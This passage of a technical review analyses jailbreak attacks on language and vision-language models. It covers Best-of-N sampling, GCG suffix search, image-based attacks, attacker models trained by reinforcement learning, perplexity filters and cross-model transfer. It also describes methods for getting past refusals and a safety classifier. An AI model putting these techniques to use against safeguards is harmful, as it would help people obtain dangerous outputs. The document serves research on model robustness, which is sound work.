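Hughes and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

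| Model | Text, N = 10,000 | Images, N = 7,200 | Sound, N = 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no sound input |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

After 7,200 attempts, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 87 per cent for text and 56 per cent for images. For images, the rate against Claude 3 Opus was 88 per cent, much higher than against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The highest rate for audio was 87 per cent, against DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3 8B. One passage of the paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a rate of 56 per cent for images after 500 attempts, but the main results give 33 per cent and a later comparison gives 32. The 56 per cent figure must be an error, since more attempts cannot produce fewer successes.

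With so many attempts, even a very accurate judge is likely to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged reply by hand. Their standard was fairly generous, though, because they counted any reply that gave relevant information as a success, even if the information was incomplete.

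Altering the request raises the success rate more than repeated sampling alone. After 500 attempts on three text models, altered requests had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeats of the unaltered request. Best-of-N also worked at a temperature of zero, where nearly all the variation comes from the input, although this setting lowered the final success rate on text models by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

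A better starting prompt helped Best-of-N, as it did random search. Hughes and colleagues began each prompt with text they had prepared to work across many requests, and randomly altered both that text and the request. This raised the success rate from 32 to 70 per cent for images on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 59 to 87 per cent for sound on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Why a successful input often fails the next time

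When Hughes and colleagues resent successful inputs to the models, only about 20 per cent of the new replies were harmful. The averages by input type were 30 per cent for text, 25 per cent for images and 15 per cent for sound. At a temperature of zero, most inputs either nearly always worked again or nearly always failed.

Luck explains part of this. If every altered version of a request has the same 1 per cent chance of success, the version that happens to succeed first still has only a 1 per cent chance the next time. A repeat rate of 20 per cent suggests that many successful inputs work more often than a typical alteration, but not that they make a harmful reply likely. Hughes and colleagues also found no clear pattern separating alterations that worked from those that failed.

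A gradient search over images can produce one picture that works on many requests, as in the toxic-corpus attack and Niu and colleagues' shared images. Best-of-N produces one harmful reply, and the attacker has to start again for the next request, though this matters little to someone who wants a single answer.

### The power law

The success rate of Best-of-N rises with N in a regular way. For most of the models, Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) approximately follows a power law:

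$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b},$$

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and type of input. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the left side by the same factor.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 per cent of requests at N = 100 and 50 per cent at N = 1,000. The negative natural log of the success rate falls from 1.609 to 0.693, a factor of about 0.43, which makes b about 0.37. Another tenfold increase in N should reduce it to about 0.299, so the predicted success rate at N = 10,000 is about 74 per cent. At N = 100,000 it would be about 88 per cent.

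Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to results for up to 1,000 attempts and predicted the rates at 7,200 or 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

The way Hughes and colleagues estimated success at small N may have contributed to this error. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original experiment stopped trying each request once it had succeeded. Hughes and colleagues then estimated success at smaller N by drawing attempts at random from these records. If a request happens to succeed early, its record is short, so a random draw is likely to include the success. For a request with a one in 1,000 chance per attempt, the true chance of success within 100 attempts is 9.5 per cent, but this procedure would give about 28 per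 cent on average. Inflated rates at small N make the curve look flatter than it is, though the rates at the full N are unaffected. The reported 41 per cent for text on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at N = 100 therefore seems too high.

### How a spread of difficulty produces the law

A power law is surprising here because no single request should follow one. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially and so eventually falls faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual requests behave this way and showed that averaging over requests of very different difficulty can produce the power law.

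In a hypothetical test set, for example, a third of the requests succeed once in 10 attempts, a third once in 1,000 and a third once in 100,000.

| N | Easy requests | Medium requests | Hard requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 1.0% | 54.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 69.8% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63.2% | 87.7% |

From N = 100 to 10,000, each tenfold increase multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.60, as a power law would. The average ASR rises slowly because when nearly all the requests in one group have succeeded, those in a harder group are only beginning to succeed. If all the requests were equally difficult and 36.5 per cent succeeded at N = 100, about 99 per cent would succeed at N = 1,000. The last increase in the table multiplies −log(ASR) by only 0.36 because no harder group remains to slow the rise.

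Schaeffer and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law in the Best-of-N experiments. The attack succeeded on every request within the limit, so there was no group of very hard requests.

They also prove which distributions of difficulty give a power law. The law has exponent b for large N if the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means that more requests are extremely hard. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives the same behaviour from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1:

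$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \simeq 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here α and β set the shape of the distribution, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. α takes the place of b. Halving the remaining failures takes ten times as many attempts if α is 0.3, and twice as many if α is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents ranging from 0.26 to 0.49 for text attacks on six commercial models.

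The exponent depends on the test set as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that test designers choose problems with a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report a neat pattern. Hughes and colleagues found that the order of difficulty of requests was similar for most pairs of models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so some requests are harder across models.

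A fitted power law implies that every request will eventually succeed, which the data cannot establish. A request that fails 10,000 times may have a one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt, or no chance at all. If a tenth of requests could never succeed, the success rate would never pass 90 per cent, but the curve might look like a power law until it neared that limit.

### Evolutionary search

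Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate inputs. It scores them, selects the better ones, and makes new candidates by changing them at random or combining parts of several. If two prompts work for different reasons, a combination may have the strengths of both. Random search resembles evolutionary search with a population of one, so it can't combine candidates.

The score can come from probabilities or from replies. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoDAN as a method guided by the probability of target tokens, which helps explain why researchers disagree about calling it black-box. Later methods also score candidates on other qualities. For example, Semantic Mirror Jailbreak searches for prompts that succeed while staying close in meaning to the original request. Rainbow Teaming keeps a varied collection of successful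 prompts, because different prompts may expose different weaknesses.

Dong and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much the evolutionary algorithm itself contributes. Studies often change the form of the prompts, the score, the feedback and the number of queries at once. In the *ECHO* experiment, changing the score alone made a large difference, so it is easy to credit the algorithm for gains that came from a better score.

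### Attacker models

An attacker language model reads the target's reply and chooses the next change to the prompt, rather than changing it at random. PAIR does this with text. In *IDEATOR* (2024), a vision-language model writes a text prompt and an image description, which an image generator turns into a picture. If the attack fails, the attacker model analyses the reply and revises both the prompt and the description. The method also starts over several times on each request, in case the first approach fails.

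IDEATOR's main test targeted the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, from 2023, and people judged the model's replies to 100 harmful requests. The model complied with 35 per cent of the requests without an attack and 45 per cent after one attempt. With seven starts of up to three rounds each, the rate reached 94 per cent, and a successful attack took 5.34 queries on average. A white-box attack that optimised an image and text together also reached 94 per cent, but it used one input for all requests, while IDEATOR could try 21 different inputs on each.

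Most of IDEATOR's gain seems to come from repeated attempts. Three fresh starts without revision succeeded on 64 per cent of requests, and one start with two revisions succeeded on 68 per cent. Both used three attempts, so using the replies to revise added at most a few points, within the margin of error for 100 requests. Seven fresh starts without revision succeeded on 85 per cent. If every request had the same 45 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, seven attempts would have succeeded on over 98 per cent, so difficulty varied between requests here too.

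IDEATOR's attacker model starts from scratch on every request. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) instead improves the attacker over many requests. A language model first analyzes failed attacks and rewrites the attacker's general instructions. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacker's weights, using a judge's harm score as the reward. The method requires access to the attacker's weights, but only to the target's replies.

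The attacker was trained against GPT-4o and tested on 1,680 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of safety tests that pair images with text. IDEATOR used the same base attacker model in these tests.

| Target model | IDEATOR | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) | 56.7% | 79.3% |
| Seed 2.0 (2026) | 62.9% | 83.0% |

The abstract gives slightly lower rates for the trained attacker, between 78.9 and 82.3 per cent. On GPT-4o, the untrained attacker with generic instructions succeeded 35.4 per cent of the time. Better instructions alone raised this to 68.7 per cent and reinforcement learning alone to 63.2 per cent. A second judge gave nearly the same success rates, which suggests that the attacker was not just exploiting the mistakes of the judge whose scores it was trained on.

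The improvement varied widely with the type of request. On GPT-4o, the trained attacker succeeded on 85 per cent of requests about government decisions, compared with 27 per cent for IDEATOR. For requests involving hate speech, its success rate was 94 per cent, compared with IDEATOR's 70 per cent. It did slightly worse than IDEATOR on requests involving illegal activity, succeeding on 88 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

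## Token-level attacks compared with image attacks

An image search can change its input in small steps, while a text search has to replace whole tokens. Several papers conclude that this makes multimodal models easier to jailbreak through images than through text. Their results seem to support this, but some of the gaps they report have other causes. In one comparison, the text attack never searched on the target model. In another, one method had twenty tries at each request and the other had one.

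### How GCG chooses a token

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG, the best-known token-level attack, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens to a harmful request. GCG then changes the suffix one token at a time to make an affirmative target more likely, so it minimises the same loss as many of the image attacks.

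Each step starts with one pass of backpropagation, which gives the slope g_i of the loss at the embedding of each suffix token z_i. If E_v is the embedding of another token v, replacing z_i with v should change the loss by about

$$\Delta_i(v) = g_i \cdot (E_v - E_{z_i}).$$

At each position, GCG shortlists the tokens with the most negative values. According to *AttnGCG* (2024), it then randomly samples from the shortlisted swaps, runs the model on each resulting string and keeps the string with the lowest actual loss. GCG doesn't compare these strings with the current one, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

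Suppose the vocabulary contains only "apple", "river" and "seven", the suffix is "apple", and each word's embedding is a single number e. The invented loss is 4 − e + 0.4e², which has a slope of −1 at "apple".

| Word | Embedding | Loss predicted from the slope | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple (current) | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| river | 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| seven | 3 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The gradient ranks "seven" first because it lies farthest in the downhill direction. But the loss curves upwards before that point, so swapping in "seven" would make the suffix worse. GCG tests both words and chooses "river" because it gives the lower loss. If the shortlist had held only one word, GCG would have tested only "seven" and ended with a loss of 4.6.

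Taking the best string at each step can also lead the search away from a better one. Suppose the suffix has two words and starts as "apple apple". The best single swap gives "river apple", with a loss of 3.4, and the next best gives "apple seven", with 3.6. If "seven seven" has a loss of 1.2, GCG still chooses "river apple", which is two swaps away from it, over "apple seven", which is only one. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Breadth Beats Depth* that several GCG-style searches end on suffixes with much higher losses than others they could have reached.

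### How far the ranking can be trusted

On real models, the gradient ranks token swaps poorly. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their ranking by actual loss. Over 640 samples, the agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Penalising tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current token's raised the agreement to 0.285, which fits the toy example, where the distant word was the misleading one. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that activates chosen features inside a model, found that the swaps that lowered the loss were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranks, with a somewhat larger share at the very top.

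GCG can work with a bad ranking because it uses trial runs to make the final choice. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the exact gradient with a guess computed from the model's hidden states by a linear formula. On HarmBench requests, GCG succeeded 50.9 per cent of the time with guessed gradients and 49.4 per cent with exact ones on the 2024 model Qwen2.5-3B. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 19.4 and 17.2 per cent. Random suffixes with no search succeeded only 5.9 and 8.1 per cent of the time on the two models, respectively.

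That experiment did not test random swaps followed by the same trial runs, so it leaves open how much the gradient adds. *Claudini* (2026) offers some evidence by comparing 33 existing methods, each given the same amount of computation, on making five open models write random sequences of tokens. GCG reached an average loss of 4.43, and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 12.33. The random search ran without the hand-written prompt and starting strings that had helped it in jailbreak tests, so this result is a fairer measure of the search alone. The two methods differ in more than their use of gradients, but a gap this large suggests that even a poor gradient-based ranking of swaps is much better than none when each step has hundreds of thousands to choose from.

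### Progress since GCG

Researchers have published dozens of successors to GCG, usually with results showing that the new method performs best. The new methods compare less favorably when every method gets the same budget. In the *Claudini* results below, "tuned" means that an automatic procedure tried 100 combinations of settings for the method on one of the five models, Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Method | Average loss, five models | Loss on Llama-2-7B |
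|---|---|---|
| GCG, untuned | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| Best successor, untuned | 3.23 | 3.41 |
| Best successor, tuned | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| Best AI-designed methods (two tied) | 1.85 | 4.17 and 4.49 |

Untuned GCG came eighth of the 33. Tuning it closed nearly the whole gap to the best untuned successor, so when a paper compares a carefully tuned new method with GCG's default settings, the improvement could easily come from the tuning rather than the new method. *Faster-GCG*, which was meant to fix the ranking, averaged about 10.8, far worse than GCG. The best tuned successor did beat tuned GCG by a clear margin, so there has also been real progress.

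Claude Opus 4.6 produced the AI-designed methods by repeatedly writing, testing and revising attack algorithms. It mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted their settings. Its best methods cut the average loss by more than half compared with GCG. On Llama-2-7B, however, they did no better than GCG with its default settings, even though Claude had used that model during development.

*Claudini* ranks attacks by their loss on random tokens, which does not measure how well they jailbreak a model. It removed most parts that only make sense for jailbreaking, such as judges of harm and penalties for refusals. The version of GCG that rewards whole replies had beaten ordinary GCG in jailbreak tests, but it came third from last after a token-matching score replaced its judge. *Claudini* also ran one test with harmful requests, on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model from 2025 that labels messages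 as safe or unsafe. The best existing method made the model label 19 of 40 harmful requests as safe, and the best AI-designed method raised that to 32. A wrong label helps an attacker get past a filter, but the model does not give a harmful answer itself.

GCG's success rate also varies so much between models that an image attack can look much better or much worse than GCG depending on the model. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open chat models with 100 requests from AdvBench and measured success rates of 11 per cent on DeepSeek's 7B model, 40 on Llama-2, 45 on Qwen2.5, 91 on Vicuna-1.5 and 94 on Mistral. Ciosek and colleagues got no more than 5 per cent on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Xiao and colleagues measured 43.7 per cent for GCG and 29.8 per cent for a variant published as an improvement, with the same number of steps for each.

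### The closest comparison, on Chameleon

Rando and colleagues avoided that problem by attacking one model, Chameleon-7B, with both images and text. For both, they used the same affirmative targets, 80 requests and judges, and searched separately for each request. An attacker can test the resulting image with the smooth approximation of the image tokenizer still in place or with the real tokenizer restored.

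| Attack on Chameleon-7B (2024) | Successes out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 2.5% |
| GCG | 51 | 63.8% |
| Image, embedding approximation left in place | 56 | 70.0% |
| Image, token-mix approximation left in place | 57 | 71.3% |
| Image from the embedding approximation, real tokenizer | 0 | 0% |
| Image from the token-mix approximation, real tokenizer | 38 | 47.5% |

The paper's conclusion that images outperform text is based on a difference of five or six requests. If the two sets of results were independent, the larger difference, 7.5 points, would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Both attacks were tested on the same requests, which could make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the published totals do not show which requests each attack succeeded on.

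With the real tokenizer, GCG succeeds more often than the image attacks. Its suffix already consists of tokens that the model accepts, so it loses no successes, while the better image attack falls to 38 successes, 13 fewer than GCG. That gap is slightly larger than its margin of error. The embedding approximation fails completely, probably because it lets the search use vectors that match no codebook entry, and the real tokenizer replaces all of them.

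An attacker can leave the approximation in place only on a copy of the model that they run themselves, and someone with that much control has easier options. Rando and colleagues also tested a method that finds a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing and subtracts it while the model runs. Using 20 example requests, this method succeeded on 81.3 per cent of the test requests, more than any image or suffix did.

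Image attacks have a clearer advantage in computation. Successful searches of both kinds took around 100 steps. An image step needs one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 image tokens, while a GCG step needs one backward pass and hundreds of forward passes over 20 text tokens. Rando and colleagues count a backward pass as three forward passes and calculate 400,000 units of computation for an image and 1,060,000 for a suffix, so the image takes about 38 per cent as much. If a backward pass takes only as much computation as two forward passes, as *Claudini* assumes, the figure is about 30 per cent.

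Even that estimate may understate the saving, because it counts only the tokens that each attack adds, and every trial must also process the request and the target. If these total 40 tokens, each GCG trial becomes three times as long, while an image pass grows by only 4 per cent. However, the estimate also leaves out training the approximation, which the attacker has to do once for each model.

**Tuning.** The image attack was tuned more than GCG. Changing one setting of its token-mix approximation moved its success rate between 12.9 and 71.3 per cent, and the comparison uses the best value. GCG ran with one configuration for at most 200 steps, compared with 500 for the image attack. The *Claudini* results make it plausible that a tuned GCG would have succeeded on five or six more requests.

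**One input for many requests.** The gap was wider when Rando and colleagues used 10 requests to find a single input and tested it on the 80 others. An image from the embedding approximation succeeded on 72.5 per cent and a GCG suffix on 50 per cent, a difference of 18 requests and well outside the margin of error. With 20 training requests, the rates were 72.5 and 46.3 per cent. But images of this kind failed every time with the real tokenizer in the other experiment. Images from the token-mix approximation reached 53.8 per cent after 10 training requests, succeeding on only three more requests than GCG. The GCG figure is uncertain because one judge called half of the replies unsafe and the other called 60 per cent of them refusals, so at least a tenth of the replies were counted as both.

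### Detection by perplexity

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a defender can look for text that the model itself finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens w_1 to w_n, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If a prompt has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4. Adding two tokens with a probability of 0.001 each raises it to about 10. A filter that rejects prompts above a perplexity threshold could then block the longer prompt. Rando and colleagues take the idea of this filter from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023).

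Chameleon predicts image tokens as well as text tokens, so perplexity can be calculated for its images too. Suffixes that GCG optimised for a single request raised average perplexity by 2.51 compared with the request alone. Jailbreak images lowered it by 1.14 or 1.21, depending on the approximation, compared with ordinary images. Rando and colleagues conclude that a perplexity filter would miss the jailbreak images.

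They are probably right, but the contrast with text is less clear than it looks from these numbers. Suffixes optimised on 20 requests raised perplexity by 3.02, but those optimised on 10 raised it by only 0.14, which would be very hard to detect. These figures are also averages, and a filter's usefulness depends on how much the perplexities of harmful and ordinary prompts overlap. Perplexity needs discrete tokens, so the figure for images from the embedding approximation presumably describes the tokens that the real tokenizer assigns to them, and the attack did not work with those tokens.

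In an adapter-based model, image attacks evade perplexity filters. The image enters the language model as vectors, to which the model assigns no probabilities, so the filter can score only the written request. Text attacks can also stay below the threshold if they use fluent language, as PAIR's prompts do. High perplexity is a weakness of searches that choose tokens without regard to fluency, and it matters only to perplexity filters. Circuit breakers, which act on the model's internal states, cut the success rates of both GCG and the image attacks to 10 per cent or less.

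### What Zer0-Jack's baselines measure

*Zer0-Jack* reports the largest published gap between image and text attacks, with a success rate of 95 per cent for its image attack on MiniGPT-4 and 13 per cent for GCG. Chen and colleagues optimised the GCG suffixes on LLaMA2 and transferred them to MiniGPT-4, to imitate an attacker without access to the weights. They also transferred one of the image attacks, and its result shows that transfer accounts for most of the gap.

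| Input | Where the search ran | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | INF-MLLM1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, black picture | no search | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG suffix | another model | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| Optimised image | another model | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| Optimised image, exact gradients | the target | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| Optimised image, Zer0-Jack | the target | 95% | 90% | 88% |

Transferred images and transferred text performed equally poorly on all three models. The improvement comes from searching on the target model, but the table doesn't include a text search on the target. Chen and colleagues also describe the AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as transferred, so these baselines have the same disadvantage.

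Eddoubi and colleagues' results suggest what the missing row might contain. GCG succeeded on 91 per cent of requests when it searched on Vicuna-1.5 directly, but suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on only 24 per cent when placed in the same position. Zer0-Jack succeeded on 90 per cent against LLaVA-1.5, which contains a further-trained version of Vicuna-1.5. The similar rates for GCG's direct search and Zer0-Jack give no reason to expect a large advantage for images, but the comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different samples of AdvBench and the extra training may have changed how the model responds to suffixes.

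Unlike Zer0-Jack, GCG needs the target model's weights. The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues was already available as a fair text-based comparison, since it needs only the same access as Zer0-Jack, but Chen and colleagues did not test it. They chose to attack images partly because zeroth-order gradient estimates are too inaccurate to guide swaps of whole tokens. An attacker who can see only the model's probabilities can therefore estimate gradients for images, but has to use random changes or similar methods for text.

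### Turning an image into text

Niu and colleagues converted a jailbreak image into a text attack. After finding a jailbreak image for MiniGPT-4, they took the vectors that the model's connector passes to its language model. For each vector, they looked up the tokens with the closest embeddings, which gave a short list of candidates for each position. Picking one token from each list produced a string that they could try on the language model without an image.

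They tested the strings on LLaMA-2 with 100 requests that the search had not used.

| Attack on LLaMA-2 (2023) | Tries per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closest token at every position | 1 | 30% |
| Random choice from the lists | 1 | 33.8% |
| Random choice from the lists | 5 | 86% |
| Random choice from the lists | 20 | 93% |
| GCG | 1 | 84% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that their method is better than GCG because its success rate was 93 per cent and GCG's was 84. With one try each, GCG succeeded about two and a half times as often as their method. Repeated tries alone could account for the rest of their method's success. If every request had a 33.8 per cent chance of success on each independent try, five tries would succeed 87 per cent of the time, almost exactly the measured rate. GCG could also have had more tries, because it evaluates many suffixes during a search, and trying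 all of them greatly raised success on the same model in the *AmpleGCG* experiment.

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality* that the conversion took 0.37 hours per category of harm, compared with 11.2 hours for GCG. They could use MiniGPT-4 as it was, but an attacker targeting a language model with no multimodal version would first have to train a connector for it.

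This second study tested nine categories of harm separately, again comparing several converted strings with one GCG suffix. On new requests from the category used in the search, the converted strings averaged 85 per cent and GCG averaged 75. On requests from the other eight categories, they averaged 79 per cent and GCG 80, and the converted strings did better in only four of nine cases. The paper nevertheless describes its method as transferring better between categories, citing one of those four cases.

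Comparing the image attack on MiniGPT-4 with GCG on LLaMA-2 is more informative about images and text, though Niu and colleagues do not make this comparison. Their image, shared across requests, succeeded against MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2 on 88 per cent of training requests and 92 per cent of unseen ones, with a single try. GCG on LLaMA-2 succeeded on 88 and 84 per cent. MiniGPT-4 leaves its language model unchanged, so both attacks were tested against the same safety training. Their success rates were equal on training requests, and the eight-point difference on unseen requests is within the margin of error of about nine points.

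### What continuous input contributes

An experiment without images provides the clearest evidence that continuous input makes a search easier. Ciosek and colleagues attacked three language models by directly changing the embeddings of the request, within a fixed bound, and ran GCG on the same models. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, with ten gradient steps for the embedding attack.

| Model | Changed embeddings | GCG |
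|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 49.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 72.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 35.6% | 5.0% |

The embedding attack also took less time per request. Its requests were harder, because Ciosek and colleagues left out those that a model would answer without an attack, and apparently did not do so for GCG. But it also had more freedom, since it could alter every token of the request while GCG changed only a suffix. The two searches used different scores as well, so continuity may not explain the whole gap, although it is the most obvious difference.

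An attacker can't type vectors that match no token into a chat window, but can deliver them through an image in an adapter-based model. This practical advantage of image attacks reduces the computation the search needs, lets the attacker estimate gradients from probabilities, and prevents a perplexity filter from detecting the attack. Chameleon's tokenizer removes most of this advantage, as the results with the real tokenizer show.

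The evidence does not support a large advantage in success rate for image attacks when both kinds of attack can search on the target and have the same number of tries. On Chameleon and LLaMA-2, the difference was within the margin of error. Zer0-Jack's lead over GCG reflects access to the target, and the lead of the converted strings reflects extra tries. The Best-of-N results suggest that image attacks may even be weaker than token-level attacks when a method does not use small steps.

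## Whether an attack found on one model works on another

A jailbreak transfers if it works on a model that the search did not use. An attacker who can see only a commercial model's replies may depend on transfer. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, but it may not transfer. For example, an image might make LLaVA answer 90 of 100 unseen requests and have no effect on other models. A jailbreak can also transfer without being universal, as when an image made for a single request gets five other models to answer it.

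Published results on image transfer conflict, partly because some of them lack a baseline showing how often the target complies without an attack.

### Evidence for transfer

Niu and colleagues searched for an image that would maximize the summed log-likelihood of the affirmative targets across three versions of MiniGPT-4, two containing Vicuna and one containing LLaMA-2. They used 25 requests for the search, then tested the image with 100 other requests on four models from 2023 that the search had not used.

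| Target model | One image, all successes | One image, direct answers | Two images, all successes | Two images, direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 55% | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 41% | 18% | 59% | 25% |
| InstructBLIP | 24% | 2% | 33% | 6% |
| LLaVA | 25% | 25% | 28% | 28% |

The paper's main figures are 59, 59, 33 and 28 per cent for two images, where a request apparently counts as a success if either image worked. On MiniGPT-v2, a second independent image as good as the first would have raised the rate from 41 to about 65 per cent, so the extra try can explain the increase. The successes that were not direct answers either partly answered the request and also described the picture, or just repeated the request.

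Niu and colleagues conclude that searching on more models improves transfer. When they added the LLaMA-2 version to the two Vicuna versions, direct answers rose 1 to 8 points, which is within the margin of error for each target.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test and found almost no transfer. They used over 40 open models, mostly from Prismatic, a family of adapter-based models that combine different vision encoders, language models and training data. They optimised images separately against 30 of the models, starting from noise or a photograph and using three collections of requests and harmful replies.

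Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, but almost none had any effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images made by searching on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

The search on eight models took about as many steps as a search on one and reached the same loss. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that there are so many possible images that a search can find one that works on all eight models but not on a ninth.

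Image attacks did transfer between near copies of a model. In one experiment, four models started with the same encoder, language model and connector weights and then trained on overlapping data. An attack image found using one of them raised the ratings of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the attacked model. These percentages are Claude 3 Opus's average ratings of how harmful and helpful the replies were, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, not shares of successful requests.

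Further training of a model weakened attack images already found on it. An image found after one pass through the training data scored about 40 per cent after three passes, only 10 points above the rating with no attack. Transfer failed completely when the second model's connector had been trained alone before being trained together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way image vectors enter the language model is critical to transfer. Searching on eight near copies of a model brought the rating on a ninth close to its maximum, except when the ninth was the one trained in two stages, but an attacker is unlikely to have eight near copies of a commercial model.

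### Why the two studies disagree

Schaeffer and colleagues offer several conjectures about why their results conflict with those of Niu and colleagues, some more convincing than others. They say that Niu's team counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but Niu's team writes that it counted irrelevant replies as failures. Schaeffer's team also suspects that Niu's team started its search from a harmful picture, such as a grenade, which would encourage replies about the picture. However, Niu's team describes starting from plain grey in the matching white-box experiment.

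The looser definition of success explains much of the result on MiniGPT-v2 and InstructBLIP, but not the results on mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA, where every success was a direct answer.

For those two models, the missing baseline matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their own models scored around 25 per cent with no attack, close to the 28 per cent on LLaVA. They also gave LLaVA a request for a fake news article that Niu and colleagues had used to illustrate transfer, and got almost the same reply without an image. But LLaVA's baseline is uncertain, since Chen and colleagues measured 0 to 1 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 with a different judge. Neither paper gives a baseline for mPLUG-Owl2, so its 59 per cent remains unexplained. Running the same 100 requests with a plain grey picture would show how much of that score came from the attack.

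### Transfer after subtracting the baseline

Chen and colleagues tested whether Zer0-Jack's images transfer by optimising them on MiniGPT-4 for 168 requests and trying them on three other models. They reported baselines for this test.

| Target model | Original picture | Transferred image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 14.3% | 54.2% | 39.9 points |
| INF-MLLM1 (2023) | 26.2% | 54.8% | 28.6 points |
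| GPT-4o (2024) | 40.5% | 51.8% | 11.3 points |

The gain on GPT-4o barely exceeds its margin of error of about 11 points. The gains on the two open models are large but puzzling. In the same paper and on the same requests, images optimised on another model with exact gradients raised success on LLaVA-1.5 by 16 points and lowered it on INF-MLLM1 by 7. The paper does not explain why Zer0-Jack's images transferred so much better.

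*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether images optimised against LLaVA-1.5 with an ordinary gradient attack also worked on other models. With one image per request, the attack succeeded on 53 of 100 requests to InstructBLIP, 36 to Idefics3 (2024) and 26 to LLaVA-1.6 (2024). It succeeded on at most one request to each of Llama 3.2 Vision (2024), Qwen2.5-VL, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (all 2025). Trying 100 different images on each request raised the success rate to 61 per cent on LLaVA-1.6 and 10 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1 per cent on GPT-5.

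Lin and colleagues attribute the failures on Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL to architecture, calling both models early-fusion. But both have a separate vision encoder, and stronger refusal training would produce the same pattern.

The FORCE paper also reports that jailbreak images are fragile. Very small changes to the source model's weights, meant to imitate a move to another model, made a successful image fail. FORCE looks for images that survive small changes and rely less on fine pixel detail. With up to 100 images per request, it raised success from 53 to 64 per cent on Idefics3. The reported 70 per cent average improvement on commercial models is relative, and on GPT-5 success rose only from 1 to 2 per cent.

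### UltraBreak: rewarding meaning and constraining the image

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces UltraBreak, a method that needs only one source model. It changes both the objective and the set of images the search can use.

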